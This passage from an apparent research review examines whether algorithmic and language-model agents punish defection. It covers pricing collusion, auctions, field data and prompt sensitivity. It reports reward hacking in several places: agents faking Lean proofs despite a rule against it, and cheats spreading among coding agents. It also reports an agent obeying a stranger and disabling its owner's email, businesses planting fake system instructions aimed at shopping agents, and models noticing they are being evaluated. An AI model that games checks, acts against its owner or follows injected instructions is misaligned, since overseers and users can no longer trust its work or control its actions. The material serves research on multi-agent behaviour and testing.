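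Here *s* is the previous pair of prices, *a* is the price the firm chose, π is the profit it made, and *s′* is the new pair of prices. The learning rate α sets how quickly new estimates replace old ones, and δ is the discount factor. The last term lets a program learn to account for later punishment. If undercutting tends to lead to a run of low prices, its estimated value falls, even though it is profitable in the round when it happens.

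The programs began by choosing prices at random and experimented less over time. They had no instructions to collude and could not communicate. Learning usually took hundreds of thousands of rounds. By the end, profits had risen 70 to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, depending on the learning settings. The figure was 85% in the main experiment, and it fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

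### Forcing a price cut

Calvano and colleagues wanted to find out why neither firm undercut the other. They waited until the programs' behavior had settled, then forced one program to cut its price for a single round, after which both chose their own prices again. This is the pricing version of the forced-defection test in the prisoner's dilemma.

In the round after one firm cut its price, the rival lowered its own by about 13%, for example from 1.78 to roughly 1.54. Both firms then raised their prices gradually, and the punishment usually ended after five to seven rounds. The cheating firm lost 3 to 4% of its discounted profit on average, and the cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of the 1,000 runs. None of the programs played grim trigger, probably because frequent experiments during training would have set it off and trapped both firms at low prices.

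The size of the cut made little difference to the size of the punishment. When the cheating firm had cut its price only from 1.78 to 1.74, both firms dropped to about 1.55 in the next round. Calvano and colleagues argue that this further drop is consistent with punishment, because a system drifting back to its resting point would not be expected to move further away first.

They also ran the experiment under conditions where the threat of punishment would have little or no effect. Firms with no memory of past prices can't punish a price cut, and their profits stayed close to the competitive level. Profits also fell as firms put less weight on future profits. At a discount factor of 0.35, they were 16% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

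### High prices without punishment

Other programs charge high prices without punishing price cuts. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found that Q-learning sellers could settle on prices well above cost even when they had no memory or gave no weight to future profits. Such sellers have failed to learn that a lower price would earn them more.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, trace this failure to how the programs experiment. Asker and colleagues had filled the tables with starting values far too high. Trying a price lowers its value, so the program moves on to another price, but it never experiments at random. It can therefore reject a good price after a few unlucky trials and not return to it. When Calvano and colleagues made memoryless sellers experiment at random instead, prices nearly always fell to 1.07, the lowest available price above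 the unit cost of 1.

Patient sellers that had experimented at random punished the forced price cut, while the sellers that had got stuck at high prices did not. This is compatible with a theoretical paper, *Learning to Charge More* (2025), which gives conditions under which Q-learners keep prices high without ever punishing, and others under which they behave like grim trigger.

### A cheat that plans ahead

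Forcing a price cut tests only one way to cheat, and another may be more profitable. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning sellers in the same market and found, much as in the original test, that a one-round cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. They then froze each seller's strategy and calculated the best possible response to it. Switching to that response, a planned series of prices, raised a firm's discounted profit by an average of 17.5%, so a seller that seemed to deter cheating could still be exploited.

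This conflicts with the 2020 paper, which reported average losses of only 0.2% from imperfect play and concluded that trained sellers left very little room for exploitation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier calculation covered only one-step changes of strategy. The training also differed, because their sellers trained for a fixed time, but the gain was still 10.4% in five pairs trained with the original stopping rule.

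They also forced a seller to raise its price, and its rival responded with the same kind of price drop in 960 of the 1,024 pairs. In about nine in ten pairs, the two programs would have returned to their usual prices from any starting point. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that the programs have no punishment mechanism. That seems too strong, because a response can deter price cuts even if price rises also trigger it, as they would with grim trigger, and this response did make simple cuts unprofitable. The 17.5% gain is the more serious problem, because it shows that the deterrence fails against an opponent that plans ahead.

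The response also depends on the partner. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired sellers from different training runs and stopped them from learning further, the average price fell from 67% of the way between the competitive and monopoly prices to 13%. When the opponent was a scripted grim trigger that started at a cooperative price, 77% of the sellers undercut it within four rounds, which permanently ended its cooperation. Calvano and colleagues saw a similar collapse when they paired separately trained sellers, although sellers that kept learning partly recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time. A deterrence score from one pair of trained sellers is therefore weak evidence of how either would respond to a new competitor.

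### Language models as sellers

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested pairs of GPT-4 agents in the same market for 300 rounds. Each agent was told to maximize long-run profit and saw the last 100 rounds and its own notes. Prices settled above the competitive level without hundreds of thousands of rounds of practice, and with one of the two prompts tested, profits came close to the monopoly level. In a repeat with GPT-5.2 in 2026, each firm earned 27.2 a round on average, compared with 22.3 under competition and 33.8 under monopoly.

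The evidence that these agents retaliate is indirect. Fish and colleagues estimated how an agent's price depended on both firms' previous prices. With the prompt that produced the highest profits, an agent charged about 1 cent less after its rival charged 10 cents less, and 48% of any change in its own price carried over to the next round.

The estimated response is far too weak to deter undercutting. At the monopoly price, a small cut gains a firm about as much as an equal cut by its rival would cost it. To deter the first cut, the rival's later cuts must add up to at least its size. The estimates imply a total of 0.103/(1 − 0.484), or about a fifth of the first cut. GPT-4 might have reacted more strongly to a large, sudden cut, but Fish and colleagues didn't test this by forcing one.

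Instead, they reset games to an earlier round, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and erased its other notes. Prices rose by about 5% of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by a similar amount, so erasing the notes can't explain the whole effect. This is decent evidence that a plan to avoid price wars keeps an agent's prices up, but it doesn't show that the agent would start a price war if its rival undercut it.

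In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) copied a running market, made one seller cut its price in the copy, and compared the rival's next price in the two versions. Because a lower price can be the best reply to a cheaper competitor, they also calculated how much a rival would lower its price if it cared only about its current profit. In this market, such a rival lowers its price by 29 to 44% of the cut, so only a larger response counts as punishment.

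Of the nine prompted setups tested in the pricing game, only GPT-5.2 clearly punished price cuts. It matched a 10% cut in full, while a rival concerned only with current profit would have matched 37% of it. But it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight games, and the results were too noisy to show whether cutting the price was profitable. The models' written reasoning did not reliably predict their behavior. Some open-weight models mentioned price wars or retaliation in up to 16% of their responses but never retaliated.

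Tran and Yu also found that a version of gpt-oss-20b that pursued only current profit produced the same kind of price correlation that Fish and colleagues had treated as a sign of punishment, so such a correlation can't show that a seller is punishing anyone.

Their most useful result for measurement comes from a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, which they trained against two rivals. One rival copied the model's last price. The other undercut the model in about half the rounds unless a costly price war stopped it. The table shows the results when a trained model from each group played a copy of itself. Prices are on a scale where 0 is competitive and 1 is monopoly, and profits are multiples of the competitive profit.

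| Rival during training | Price | Profit | Share of a 10% cut that the other seller matched | Cheater's gain from the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied the last price | 1.17 | 1.50 | 0% | 0.39 |
| Often undercut | 1.16 | 1.49 | 100% | −0.18 |

The two pairs have almost the same prices and profits. But the first model has only learned not to undercut others, so anyone can undercut it at no risk. The second has learned to match cuts, which makes a 10% cut unprofitable. Its deterrence is fragile, since cuts of up to 5% were still profitable, and only four of nine training runs produced a pair that enforced its high prices. The model never learned to wage the price war that would have stopped its training rival, apparently because it hardly ever tried one.

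Much of the other work on LLM collusion concerns prices or market shares, which can't show whether an agent would punish a rival for cheating. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents choosing how much of several products to sell divided the markets between them. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that patient agents raised prices and short-sighted ones lowered them. The threat of punishment would produce this pattern, but so would agents taking an instruction to be patient as a hint to charge more. One agent wrote that its price would avoid a price war, but this stated reason doesn't show what either seller would do if the other cut its price.

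In an auction experiment, Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents bid repeatedly for an item worth the same to both, where competition should drive profits to about zero. Each agent kept an average of 11.5% of the item's value as profit when the prompt stressed the benefits of low bids, and 0.6% when it stressed winning. The researchers didn't force either agent to raise its bid, so we again don't know whether the other would have responded.

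### German petrol stations

The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, 2024) didn't know which stations had adopted it, so they looked for sudden, lasting changes in how each station set its prices. Most of these changes came around the time the software spread.

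Stations that adopt pricing software may differ from those that don't, for example because their local market is already changing. The researchers therefore used adoption decisions by each brand's headquarters to predict adoption at its stations, because a decision made for the whole brand is less likely to reflect one station's local conditions.

In the 2020 working paper, Assad and colleagues estimated that adopting the software raised margins by 9%, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with exactly two stations, margins didn't change when one station adopted it, but rose by 28% when both did. This suggests that the two programs' responses to each other matter, since a program that simply overcharged should have had some effect by itself.

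The station data don't show that the pricing programs punish price cuts, because they contain only the prices that stations charged, not what a rival would have charged after a cut that nobody made. Margins could also have risen because two programs stopped testing lower prices, as the faulty learners did in the simulations. A delay between joint adoption and higher margins would fit software that needs time to learn, but programs could take time to reach high prices under either explanation. In their 2023 paper, Calvano and colleagues note that field studies like this one typically can't identify the mechanism. Two members of the research team, Clark and Ershov, say only that adoption "may have softened competition".

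Calvano and colleagues suggest that regulators could obtain pricing programs and test them in a simulated copy of the market, where the regulators could force a price cut.

### When deterrence harms buyers

Most of the tests described earlier count only the players' payoffs, so cooperation looks good, and so does punishment that protects it. In a market, sellers cooperate by keeping prices high, and the buyers who pay those prices aren't players. In Calvano and colleagues' simulation, moving from the competitive price to the monopoly price raises the two firms' combined profit by about 23 per 100 potential buyers and reduces consumer surplus (what buyers would have been willing to pay, minus what they did pay) by about 39. Punishment that succeeds in keeping prices high therefore costs buyers more than it earns the firms.

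An agent's habit of answering defection in kind could be useful in one job and harmful in another. If the bearings agent from the parts trade responds to short shipments by sending short shipments itself, it protects a useful exchange, and probably no one else loses. If its owner also lets it set bearing prices against a competing manufacturer, the same habit could discourage price cuts and keep prices up for every customer. An agent that let its competitor undercut it would look exploitable in a test, but customers would be better off.

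A high deterrence score is therefore not good in itself. Sellers can also overcharge buyers when the score is low. Tran and Yu's first pair of sellers never punished anyone and still charged more than a monopolist would. A tester should report what outsiders gain or lose alongside the players' scores, and include at least one game in which the players' cooperation harms outsiders.

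## Agents working with people and with one another

In a pricing experiment, researchers can force one seller to cut its price and watch how the other responds. They rarely have that control when agents do real tasks. They may stage the setting, but the agents, or the people dealing with them, decide whether anyone cheats. Observers can record what the agents then do, but can only infer why from what the agents write. One such case can show that a behavior is possible, but not how common it is.

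### One hundred agents and a faulty proof checker

In September 2026, Davide Paglieri and five colleagues at Google DeepMind published a case study of 100 agents working together on 71 mathematical problems. The agents wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. All ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro with the same core prompt, but each had its own mathematical persona, as tbreak reports. They could post on a public board, send private messages and read a shared library, which automatically stored every proof the checker accepted. The prompt forbade cheating and warned that a fake proof would earn zero credit.

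The researchers wanted to see how the agents would collaborate, and they didn't plant a cheat. In about an hour, the agents solved 37 problems honestly. One agent then discovered that it could redefine the symbols in a problem, which made the statement trivially true without changing its text. The checker accepted the result. Other agents found the fake proofs in the library and copied the method, and within 27 minutes the group had "solved" the remaining 34 problems. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* gives the breakdown:

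| Group | Share of agents | Response to the cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Used it despite the rule |
| Converts | 5% | Refused at first, then used it |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused and objected |
| Unaware | 62% | Never noticed it |

Only 38 agents knew about the cheat, and almost two thirds of them objected. One whistleblower, prover-beta, found the fakes after losing a difficult problem. It warned three other agents privately, filed bug reports and wrote in its research journal that it would stop proving until integrity was restored. Another, prover-rho, confirmed that the trick worked, declined to use it, posted a public warning and quit. Others asked the organizers to take credit away from the cheaters and reopen the problems.

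None of this stopped the cheating. *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the agents could not remove a proof, block another agent, reopen a problem or impose a penalty. Their complaints went to a feedback channel that nobody read until the run was over.

The objectors spent effort on checking proofs, and those that boycotted or quit gave up any further credit. That may not have been much of a sacrifice. In a protest that Jack Clark (2026) quotes in *Import AI 472*, prover-rho said that all the problems had already been solved by cheating, so little credit was left to win. The boycott also did not hurt the cheaters. Each problem locked permanently after the first accepted proof, so an honest agent that stopped working left more problems for everyone else.

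The zero-credit warning failed, as game theory predicts for a penalty that nobody enforces. One agent took the warning seriously until it saw other agents' fake proofs accepted, then decided it was a bluff and started cheating too. Another tried to compete honestly but started cheating after cheaters kept beating it to the answer. These explanations come from the agents' own notes, which may not give their real reasons, but the sequence of events fits the prediction.

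Paglieri and colleagues blame the design of the institution, not the agents' capacity to uphold norms. According to The Indian Express' *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?*, they recommend tools such as graduated sanctions, which start small and grow with repeated offenses. The agents clearly lacked tools, but it is much less clear that they would have used them if that required a sacrifice. Filing a complaint takes very little, and no agent had to choose between its own score and stopping a cheat, as players do in games where punishing others reduces their own earnings. A follow-up study could let agents give up one of their own submissions to have a suspicious proof rechecked, and count how many do.

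The same split between cheaters, converts and whistleblowers appeared in independent runs, so it wasn't a chance result of one run. But the 24% figure comes from one model, one task and one set of personas. At least one whistleblower had guessed that the problems were there to test its alignment, which might have encouraged it to object. The researchers cite other incidents in which agents coordinated through hidden channels with little dissent.

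### When warnings work

Warnings can slow the spread of cheating if they come before the cheat is approved. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code failed. The instructions forbade writing code to get around the test. Agents could see their teammates' submissions, and Vaid controlled what those submissions contained and whether they appeared as accepted.

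In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat. The number fell to 12 when an honest agent posted a warning and to 2 with two warnings. In another experiment, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning when the record showed that the earlier cheat had been accepted, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label. Every fake proof in the DeepMind library had passed the checker, so the whistleblowers there were working under the condition in which warnings were less effective.

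Rejecting cheats wasn't enough to prevent more cheating either. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing one in the record. Vaid suggests that a visible cheat provides both a working method and a kind of permission, and that rejection removes only the permission.

The effect also held in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbors. Three rounds after a planted agent first cheated, 30% of agents were cheating if the planted honest agents stayed silent and 12% if they posted warnings. Vaid planted the agents that gave these warnings, so the result shows the effect of warnings, not how willing agents are to give them. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. That is a good sign, but reporting a faulty test is easier than acting against a teammate.

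### Agents that obeyed strangers

People can also exploit an agent just by asking. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues set up agents running on Kimi K2.5 or Claude Opus 4.6, with email accounts, chat, long-term memory and the ability to run commands on their own machines. Each agent had an owner in charge of it. Twenty researchers interacted with the agents over two weeks, and many tried to make something go wrong.

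In the first of eleven case studies, a researcher who had no authority over an agent asked it to keep a secret. When the agent revealed that the secret existed, she told it to delete the email that contained the secret. The agent had no tool for deleting single emails, so it eventually suggested resetting its email account. She agreed, and confirmed when the agent asked. The agent then disabled its own email without reliably checking that the secret was gone.

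The agent paused before taking a drastic step, but it checked with the stranger instead of its owner, who suffered the consequences. A stronger tendency to punish wouldn't have helped, because the agent didn't treat the request as an attack. It needed to know whose instructions to follow, and it could have refused without any loss to itself or its owner. In other cases in the study, agents also complied with people who didn't own them, sometimes by disclosing sensitive information.

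Shapira and colleagues provoked these failures on purpose, though on live systems. They wanted to show that the weaknesses exist, for which one example is enough, and didn't try to estimate failure rates or count the comparable requests that the agents handled well. They also gave the agents unrestricted access to their machines and let several people talk to them, although the underlying software's makers advise against sharing an agent this way.

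### An agent that runs a shop

Customers have an obvious reason to push a shop's agent for concessions. In 2025, Anthropic put an agent named Claudius in charge of a small shop in its San Francisco office. The first version ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 for about a month, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost*. Employees talked it into giving discounts and free items and selling tungsten cubes at a large loss. It gave Anthropic employees 25% off, although they made up about 99% of its customers, according to Gadget Review's *Claude AI Tried Running a Shop and Failed Spectacularly*.

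Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which Claudius, the shopkeeper agent, had newer models, better tools and a manager, another agent called Seymour Cash. After Cash arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. But Cash refused more than 100 requests for lenient treatment and approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which give up all the revenue from a sale, while a discount gives up only part. Both agents ran on the same underlying model, so Cash had many of the same weaknesses as the shopkeeper it was supposed to restrain.

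The shop started to make money, and weeks with a loss became rare. It's hard to say how much of this came from greater resistance to pressure, because Anthropic changed several things at once and employees were getting bored of asking for deals. Anthropic gives much of the credit to a simple procedure that required Claudius to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. The company suspects that the remaining problems came from training the models to be helpful, but the trial didn't test this.

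Claudius also faced something close to a defection when an employee told it that people were taking items from the fridge without paying. Claudius wanted to message the thieves and demand payment, although it didn't know who they were. It then tried to hire the employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, less than California's minimum wage. It was evidently willing to act against thieves, but a tester who looked only at the outcome might have called it lenient.

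Anthropic later let Wall Street Journal reporters try the shop, and they found their own ways to get free goods. The OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025), an AI-generated incident summary, puts the losses at over $1,000. Most of the people involved were testing the agent or playing with it, so the sum doesn't predict what ordinary customers or professional fraudsters would take.

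### Agents that buy and sell

An agent can also lose money without anyone deceiving it. In Project Deal, the office marketplace described at the start, Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. Claude Opus 4.5 represented everyone in two of them, while in the other two each person had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*. Because the models were assigned at random, differences in the results probably come from the models rather than the people.

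VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports that the stronger model earned $2.68 more per item as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, or about $22 each, so the advantage was more than a tenth of the average price. A person who sells a snowboard too cheaply may still be better off than with no sale, so this isn't strictly an exploitation loss. Controlled bargaining tests can distinguish a smaller gain from a loss because researchers know each side's limit.

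Microsoft's researchers built a larger market in simulation. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, had agents shop for up to 100 invented customers among 300 invented businesses, such as restaurants, which had agents of their own. A purchase was worth its full value *V* to the customer if it met every requirement and nothing otherwise. With *P* for the price, and *F* equal to 1 for a purchase that fits and 0 for one that doesn't, the customer's payoff is

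$$U = V \times F - P$$

A customer can guarantee a payoff of zero by buying nothing, so an agent that buys an unsuitable meal leaves its customer below this security value by the full price of the meal.

The researchers then let some businesses lie in their descriptions, using fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors, and text disguised as system instructions to the shopping agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4.1 also resisted the lies well, as did Gemini 2.5 Flash except against the most aggressive fake instructions. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and a small Qwen model often sent every payment to the dishonest business when it used fake instructions.

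Even the models that resisted lies tended to accept the first offer they received, which an honest business could exploit. Depending on the model and the market, shopping agents did this in 60 to 100% of cases, and they almost never accepted the third offer. Bansal and colleagues infer that businesses would gain more by answering quickly than by improving their prices or quality. In a related test, customers' total payoff fell when the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Taking early offers may explain part of this drop, but the researchers didn't isolate its effect.

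The market had no refunds or reviews, and agents didn't learn from earlier purchases, so a customer's agent couldn't punish a business that lied to it, not even by shopping elsewhere next time. The experiment measures gullibility and haste, but not how these agents would respond to a business they knew had cheated them.

### How people treat machines

The people in Project Vend may have pushed harder because Claudius was a machine. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) compared how people treat human and artificial partners in nine experiments, mostly with games played only once. The artificial partners copied the choices that people had made in the same games.

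The clearest result comes from a trust game in which the first player can end the game with 30 points for each side or trust the second player, who then either shares (70 points each) or takes all 100. When a human had trusted them, 75% of people shared, but only 34% did when the partner was an AI. They weren't acting out of suspicion, because they had expected the AI to cooperate about as often as a human (83% compared with 79%).

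At those rates, a human who trusts a stranger earns about 53 points on average, well above the 30 guaranteed by not trusting. An AI that does the same earns about 24, so it would do better not to trust people. An agent that learned from games like this could reasonably become less cooperative, a danger that Karpus and colleagues also raise.

People cooperated less with an AI partner than with a human one in a one-round prisoner's dilemma (36% compared with 49%). But they treated the two about equally in a game where betraying a cooperative partner would have lowered their own score, so they seem to have cared more about gaining points than about beating a machine. In another game, people who exploited a kind partner felt less guilty when that partner was an AI. The pattern may depend on culture, since people in Japan cooperated equally with AI and human partners in a later experiment.

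Karpus and colleagues cite earlier studies of repeated games in which algorithms could learn to win people's cooperation when those people believed they were playing another person. Cooperation collapsed once people knew their partner was a machine.

More recent evidence suggests that people cooperate with an AI much more when they can talk to it. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, most of them against GPT-5.2. People cooperated in 49% of rounds when they couldn't talk to the AI, and in 84% when they could chat once before each game. With a chat before every round, they cooperated with the AI about 8 percentage points more often than with another person, although that gap had faded by the last few games. The experiment had no human pairs without chat, so it can't show whether people who couldn't talk treated the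 AI worse than they would have treated a person.

The AI mostly played like tit for tat. The payoffs were 37, 30, 17 and 0, with an 80% chance of another round, so a single defection against tit for tat gains 7 points and then loses 24 on average. Yet the AI played much the same way in the games without chat, where people defected half the time. A readiness to retaliate may deter few people until they know about it, and one conversation gave them a chance to learn about it. The conversation also let them agree to cooperate, which Anwar and Georgalos consider the main reason for the improvement.

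People who had threatened to retaliate did so only about half the time when their partner defected. GPT-5.2 rarely defected first, but once a person defected, it punished them for longer than people do. Someone who defects by mistake against such an agent could lose several rounds of cooperation.

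## Whether results survive changes of wording, setting and model

GPT-5.2 mostly played like tit for tat in its games against people, but it might have played differently with another prompt. Some researchers now check for this by repeating a test with changes that don't affect the incentives. Their results suggest that many cooperation scores depend on the prompt as well as the model, so they can't be treated as measures of a fixed trait.

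### One persona in three layouts

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, had four models play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each agent received a persona, a short description of the character it should play. This character was to maximize its long-term payoff, study the other player for exploitable patterns and stay competitive. The researchers wrote the persona as prose, as a bulleted list and as a table, and ran 30 games with each version.

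Two copies of GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2% of rounds when the persona was written as prose, 23.0% when it was a list and about 97% when it was a table. The list and the table use the same phrases, so the drop with the list must come from the layout. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated about 36 percentage points less with either the list or the table than with prose, so the slight rewording may have mattered more for this model.

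Other changes had smaller effects. Describing the moves as cooperating fairly and exploiting the other person raised GPT-5.2's cooperation by 19.3 points. Changing how the prompt presented the history changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by at most 6.2 points and had no clear effect on the other three models. One description wrongly called cooperation safer and defection riskier, although a defector always gets at least 1 point and a cooperator may get nothing. That description therefore changed what the agents were told about the game as well as the wording.

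Ye and colleagues also wanted to know whether two interacting models amplify such an effect. They measured how much a new layout changed an agent's cooperation rate against a copy of itself, $\Delta_{\text{copy}}$, and against each of four scripted opponents, $\Delta_o$. The scripts were tit for tat, always cooperate, always defect and random play. The measure is

$$A=|\Delta_{\text{copy}}|-\frac{1}{4}\sum_{o}|\Delta_o|$$

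*A* is positive when the layout mattered more between copies and negative when it mattered less. The table gives the results in percentage points.

| Model | List instead of prose: scripts | Copy | *A* | Table instead of prose: scripts | Copy | *A* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 27.1 | 75.2 | +48.1 | 58.9 | 1.2 | −57.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.5 | 77.7 | +46.2 | 42.9 | 14.3 | −28.6 |
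| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.0 | 35.7 | +28.7 | 7.4 | 36.0 | +28.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.1 | 1.3 | −8.8 | 5.5 | 7.7 | +2.2 |

Ye and colleagues emphasize the list, which had an amplified effect in three of the four models. For GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, the table gives the opposite result. (DeepSeek's +2.2 is within the range of chance.)

The GPT-5.2 figures also cast doubt on what *A* measures. GPT-5.2 cooperated with its copy almost all the time, with both the prose and the table. As long as both players cooperate, tit for tat and always cooperate behave exactly like that copy, so GPT-5.2 should have cooperated with them too. The layout could then matter only against the other two scripts, and the average effect could hardly exceed 50 points, but it was 58.9. The agents were probably reacting to some difference between the prompts for the two settings, perhaps that one prompt said "opponent"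 and the other said "other agent". *A* therefore doesn't isolate the effect of interaction.

The table result still shows that self-play can hide a change in behavior. A tester who looked only at games between copies of a model would have judged the prose and the table equivalent, even though GPT-5.2's play against scripted opponents changed a great deal.

Bin Tareaf ran a similar audit on his 12 small models. Changing only how the information was presented had a significant effect in 8 of 71 comparisons, while changing the content had one in 56 of 111. The few significant effects of presentation were large and hard to predict. For example, listing the two moves in the opposite order lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 points.

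Neither audit measured how often agents forgive defection, where a shift of only 10 points can decide whether an agent deters cheating.

### Payoff size and language

Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number leaves the incentives unchanged, so a player who cares only about the payoffs should play the same way. Han and colleagues tested this with ten multipliers from 0.01 to 1,000, in five languages, using their penalty version of the prisoner's dilemma. The table shows each model's lowest and highest cooperation rates across the multipliers.

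| Model | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.1% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3 235B | 39.9% | 49.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.2% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% | 68.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% | 91.0% |

Grok mostly defected when the numbers were very small and mostly cooperated when they were of ordinary size. The models often moved in opposite directions, so their combined average varied by only 15.4 points and did not show most of the effect.

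Instructions about character also worked unreliably. At the two smallest multipliers, all five models cooperated more when told they were selfish than when told they were cooperative. At larger multipliers, Claude and Gemini switched to the expected pattern, but Qwen and Grok didn't. The prompt described a criminal interrogation, so some models may have interpreted a "cooperative" suspect as one who helps the police, but that wouldn't explain why Claude and Gemini switched as the multiplier grew.

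Sensitivity to payoff size differed between languages by a factor of about two within each model. However, the Arabic and Chinese prompts listed penalties and then told the agent to maximize its reward, so the difference could come from the language or from the badly worded goal.

In all five models in the study, an agent's own previous move affected its next move more than its partner's previous move did. The rates Payne and Alloui-Cros reported for their 10% tournament show the opposite. For both Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, the other player's last move made a difference of about 54 percentage points and the agent's own about 37. The two studies used different models, opponents and prompts, so it's unclear which of these explains the discrepancy. To measure retaliation, a tester should compare what an agent does after its partner defects and after its partner cooperates, while holding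 the agent's own last move fixed. Otherwise, an agent that is just repeating its last move can appear to be responding to its partner.

### Writing scenarios with the right incentives

Some testers describe a dilemma as a story instead of a table of numbers. In *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023) asked paid workers and an early model, text-davinci-002, to write such stories for particular games. The researchers rejected 34 of the 80 prisoner's dilemmas that people wrote, and many of those rejected were really other games. Paid reviewers rejected 264 of the model's 400. The reviewers weren't reliable either. When the researchers rechecked 20 of the prisoner's dilemmas, they disagreed with at least one of the reviewers' majority answers on 85% of them.

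Stories about punishing someone who had broken an agreement were easier to write, but the results depended on the question format. In multiple-choice questions, larger models tended to favor punishment proportional to the harm, but in open conversations text-davinci-003 first recommended the lenient option in seven of nine cases. Telling the models whether the parties would meet again made no significant difference in any of the games, although that should matter a great deal to an agent that punishes to deter defection.

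Later models seem to write much better scenarios. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) contains 1,535 scenarios about AI risks, and 1,530 of them have the intended structure. This result isn't directly comparable with the 2023 acceptance rates, because GPT-5.1 had already filtered the set and human readers checked only five scenarios per game.

Even a payoff table can have the wrong incentives. One of Affonso's prisoner's dilemmas raises the temptation payoff from 5 to 7 and leaves the others at 3, 1 and 0. Two players who take turns exploiting each other then average 3.5 points a round, more than the 3 they would get by always cooperating, but they would score only 50% on cooperation.

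### The case against toy games

The Cooperative AI Foundation argues that more rounds of the prisoner's dilemma are unlikely to show how advanced agents will behave in the real world. It says that simple games leave out too much, and that in complex games it is hard to tell cooperativeness from general reasoning ability. Current agents also react to details unrelated to the incentives, as the audits above confirm. The foundation also objects that these games appear in models' training data, that models may not pursue goals well enough for their moves to be meaningful, and that they may detect that they are being tested.

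There is good evidence that familiar words can drive the results, at least in older models. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) found that three open-weight models with 32 to 72 billion parameters cooperated in every round of a 50-round prisoner's dilemma when asked only for a move. They still did so when the researchers removed the game's name or rescaled the payoffs, but not when they replaced the words "Cooperate" and "Defect" with neutral labels. Asking for step-by-step reasoning also changed the result, and Llama-3-70B then defected almost all the time.

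Disguising the game is therefore worthwhile, but changing the payoffs so that the familiar answer is wrong is a stronger check. Bin Tareaf did this by making cooperation the better move in every round, whatever the other player did. Qwen3-32B never defected in the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of final rounds, as if it were playing the ordinary game. He also asked the models whether they recognized each game. Their answers didn't predict how they played, so a model's failure to name a game is poor evidence that the disguise worked.

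The objection about weak goal pursuit is a reason to test whether an agent understands the game before interpreting its choices. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku appeared to misread small payoffs in Vietnamese and maximized its penalties when it should have minimized them. Without a check, a tester might mistake such an error for generosity or spite. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) reports that reasoning models estimated the payoffs of games more accurately than other models did.

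Incompetence is also a less plausible explanation for models' behavior than it used to be. Affonso found that models now converge on rational play in competitive games but still differ in how much they cooperate. GPT-5.6 Sol's breaches in the contract simulation are hard to attribute to confusion because they were well timed.

Stronger models can still be sensitive to wording. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) placed models in a simulation where each instance earned credits to pay for its own computing and shut down if it ran out. GPT-5.6 Sol usually accepted its own shutdown if its "continuation" would receive 10,000 extra credits, but almost never did when the otherwise identical description said "fork" instead.

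### Whether agents notice the test

An agent that suspects it is being tested might retaliate in the measured way it thinks the tester wants, then behave differently in a real dispute. Perrault and Wilder searched 400 responses from each of three models for mentions of being in an evaluation or simulation. With the ordinary version of the prompt, GLM 5.3 mentioned it in 19% of responses and Claude Fable 5.1 in 4%. When the prompt stated that it was an evaluation, the shares rose only to 46% and 29%. GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned it in 4 of 400 responses across all versions.

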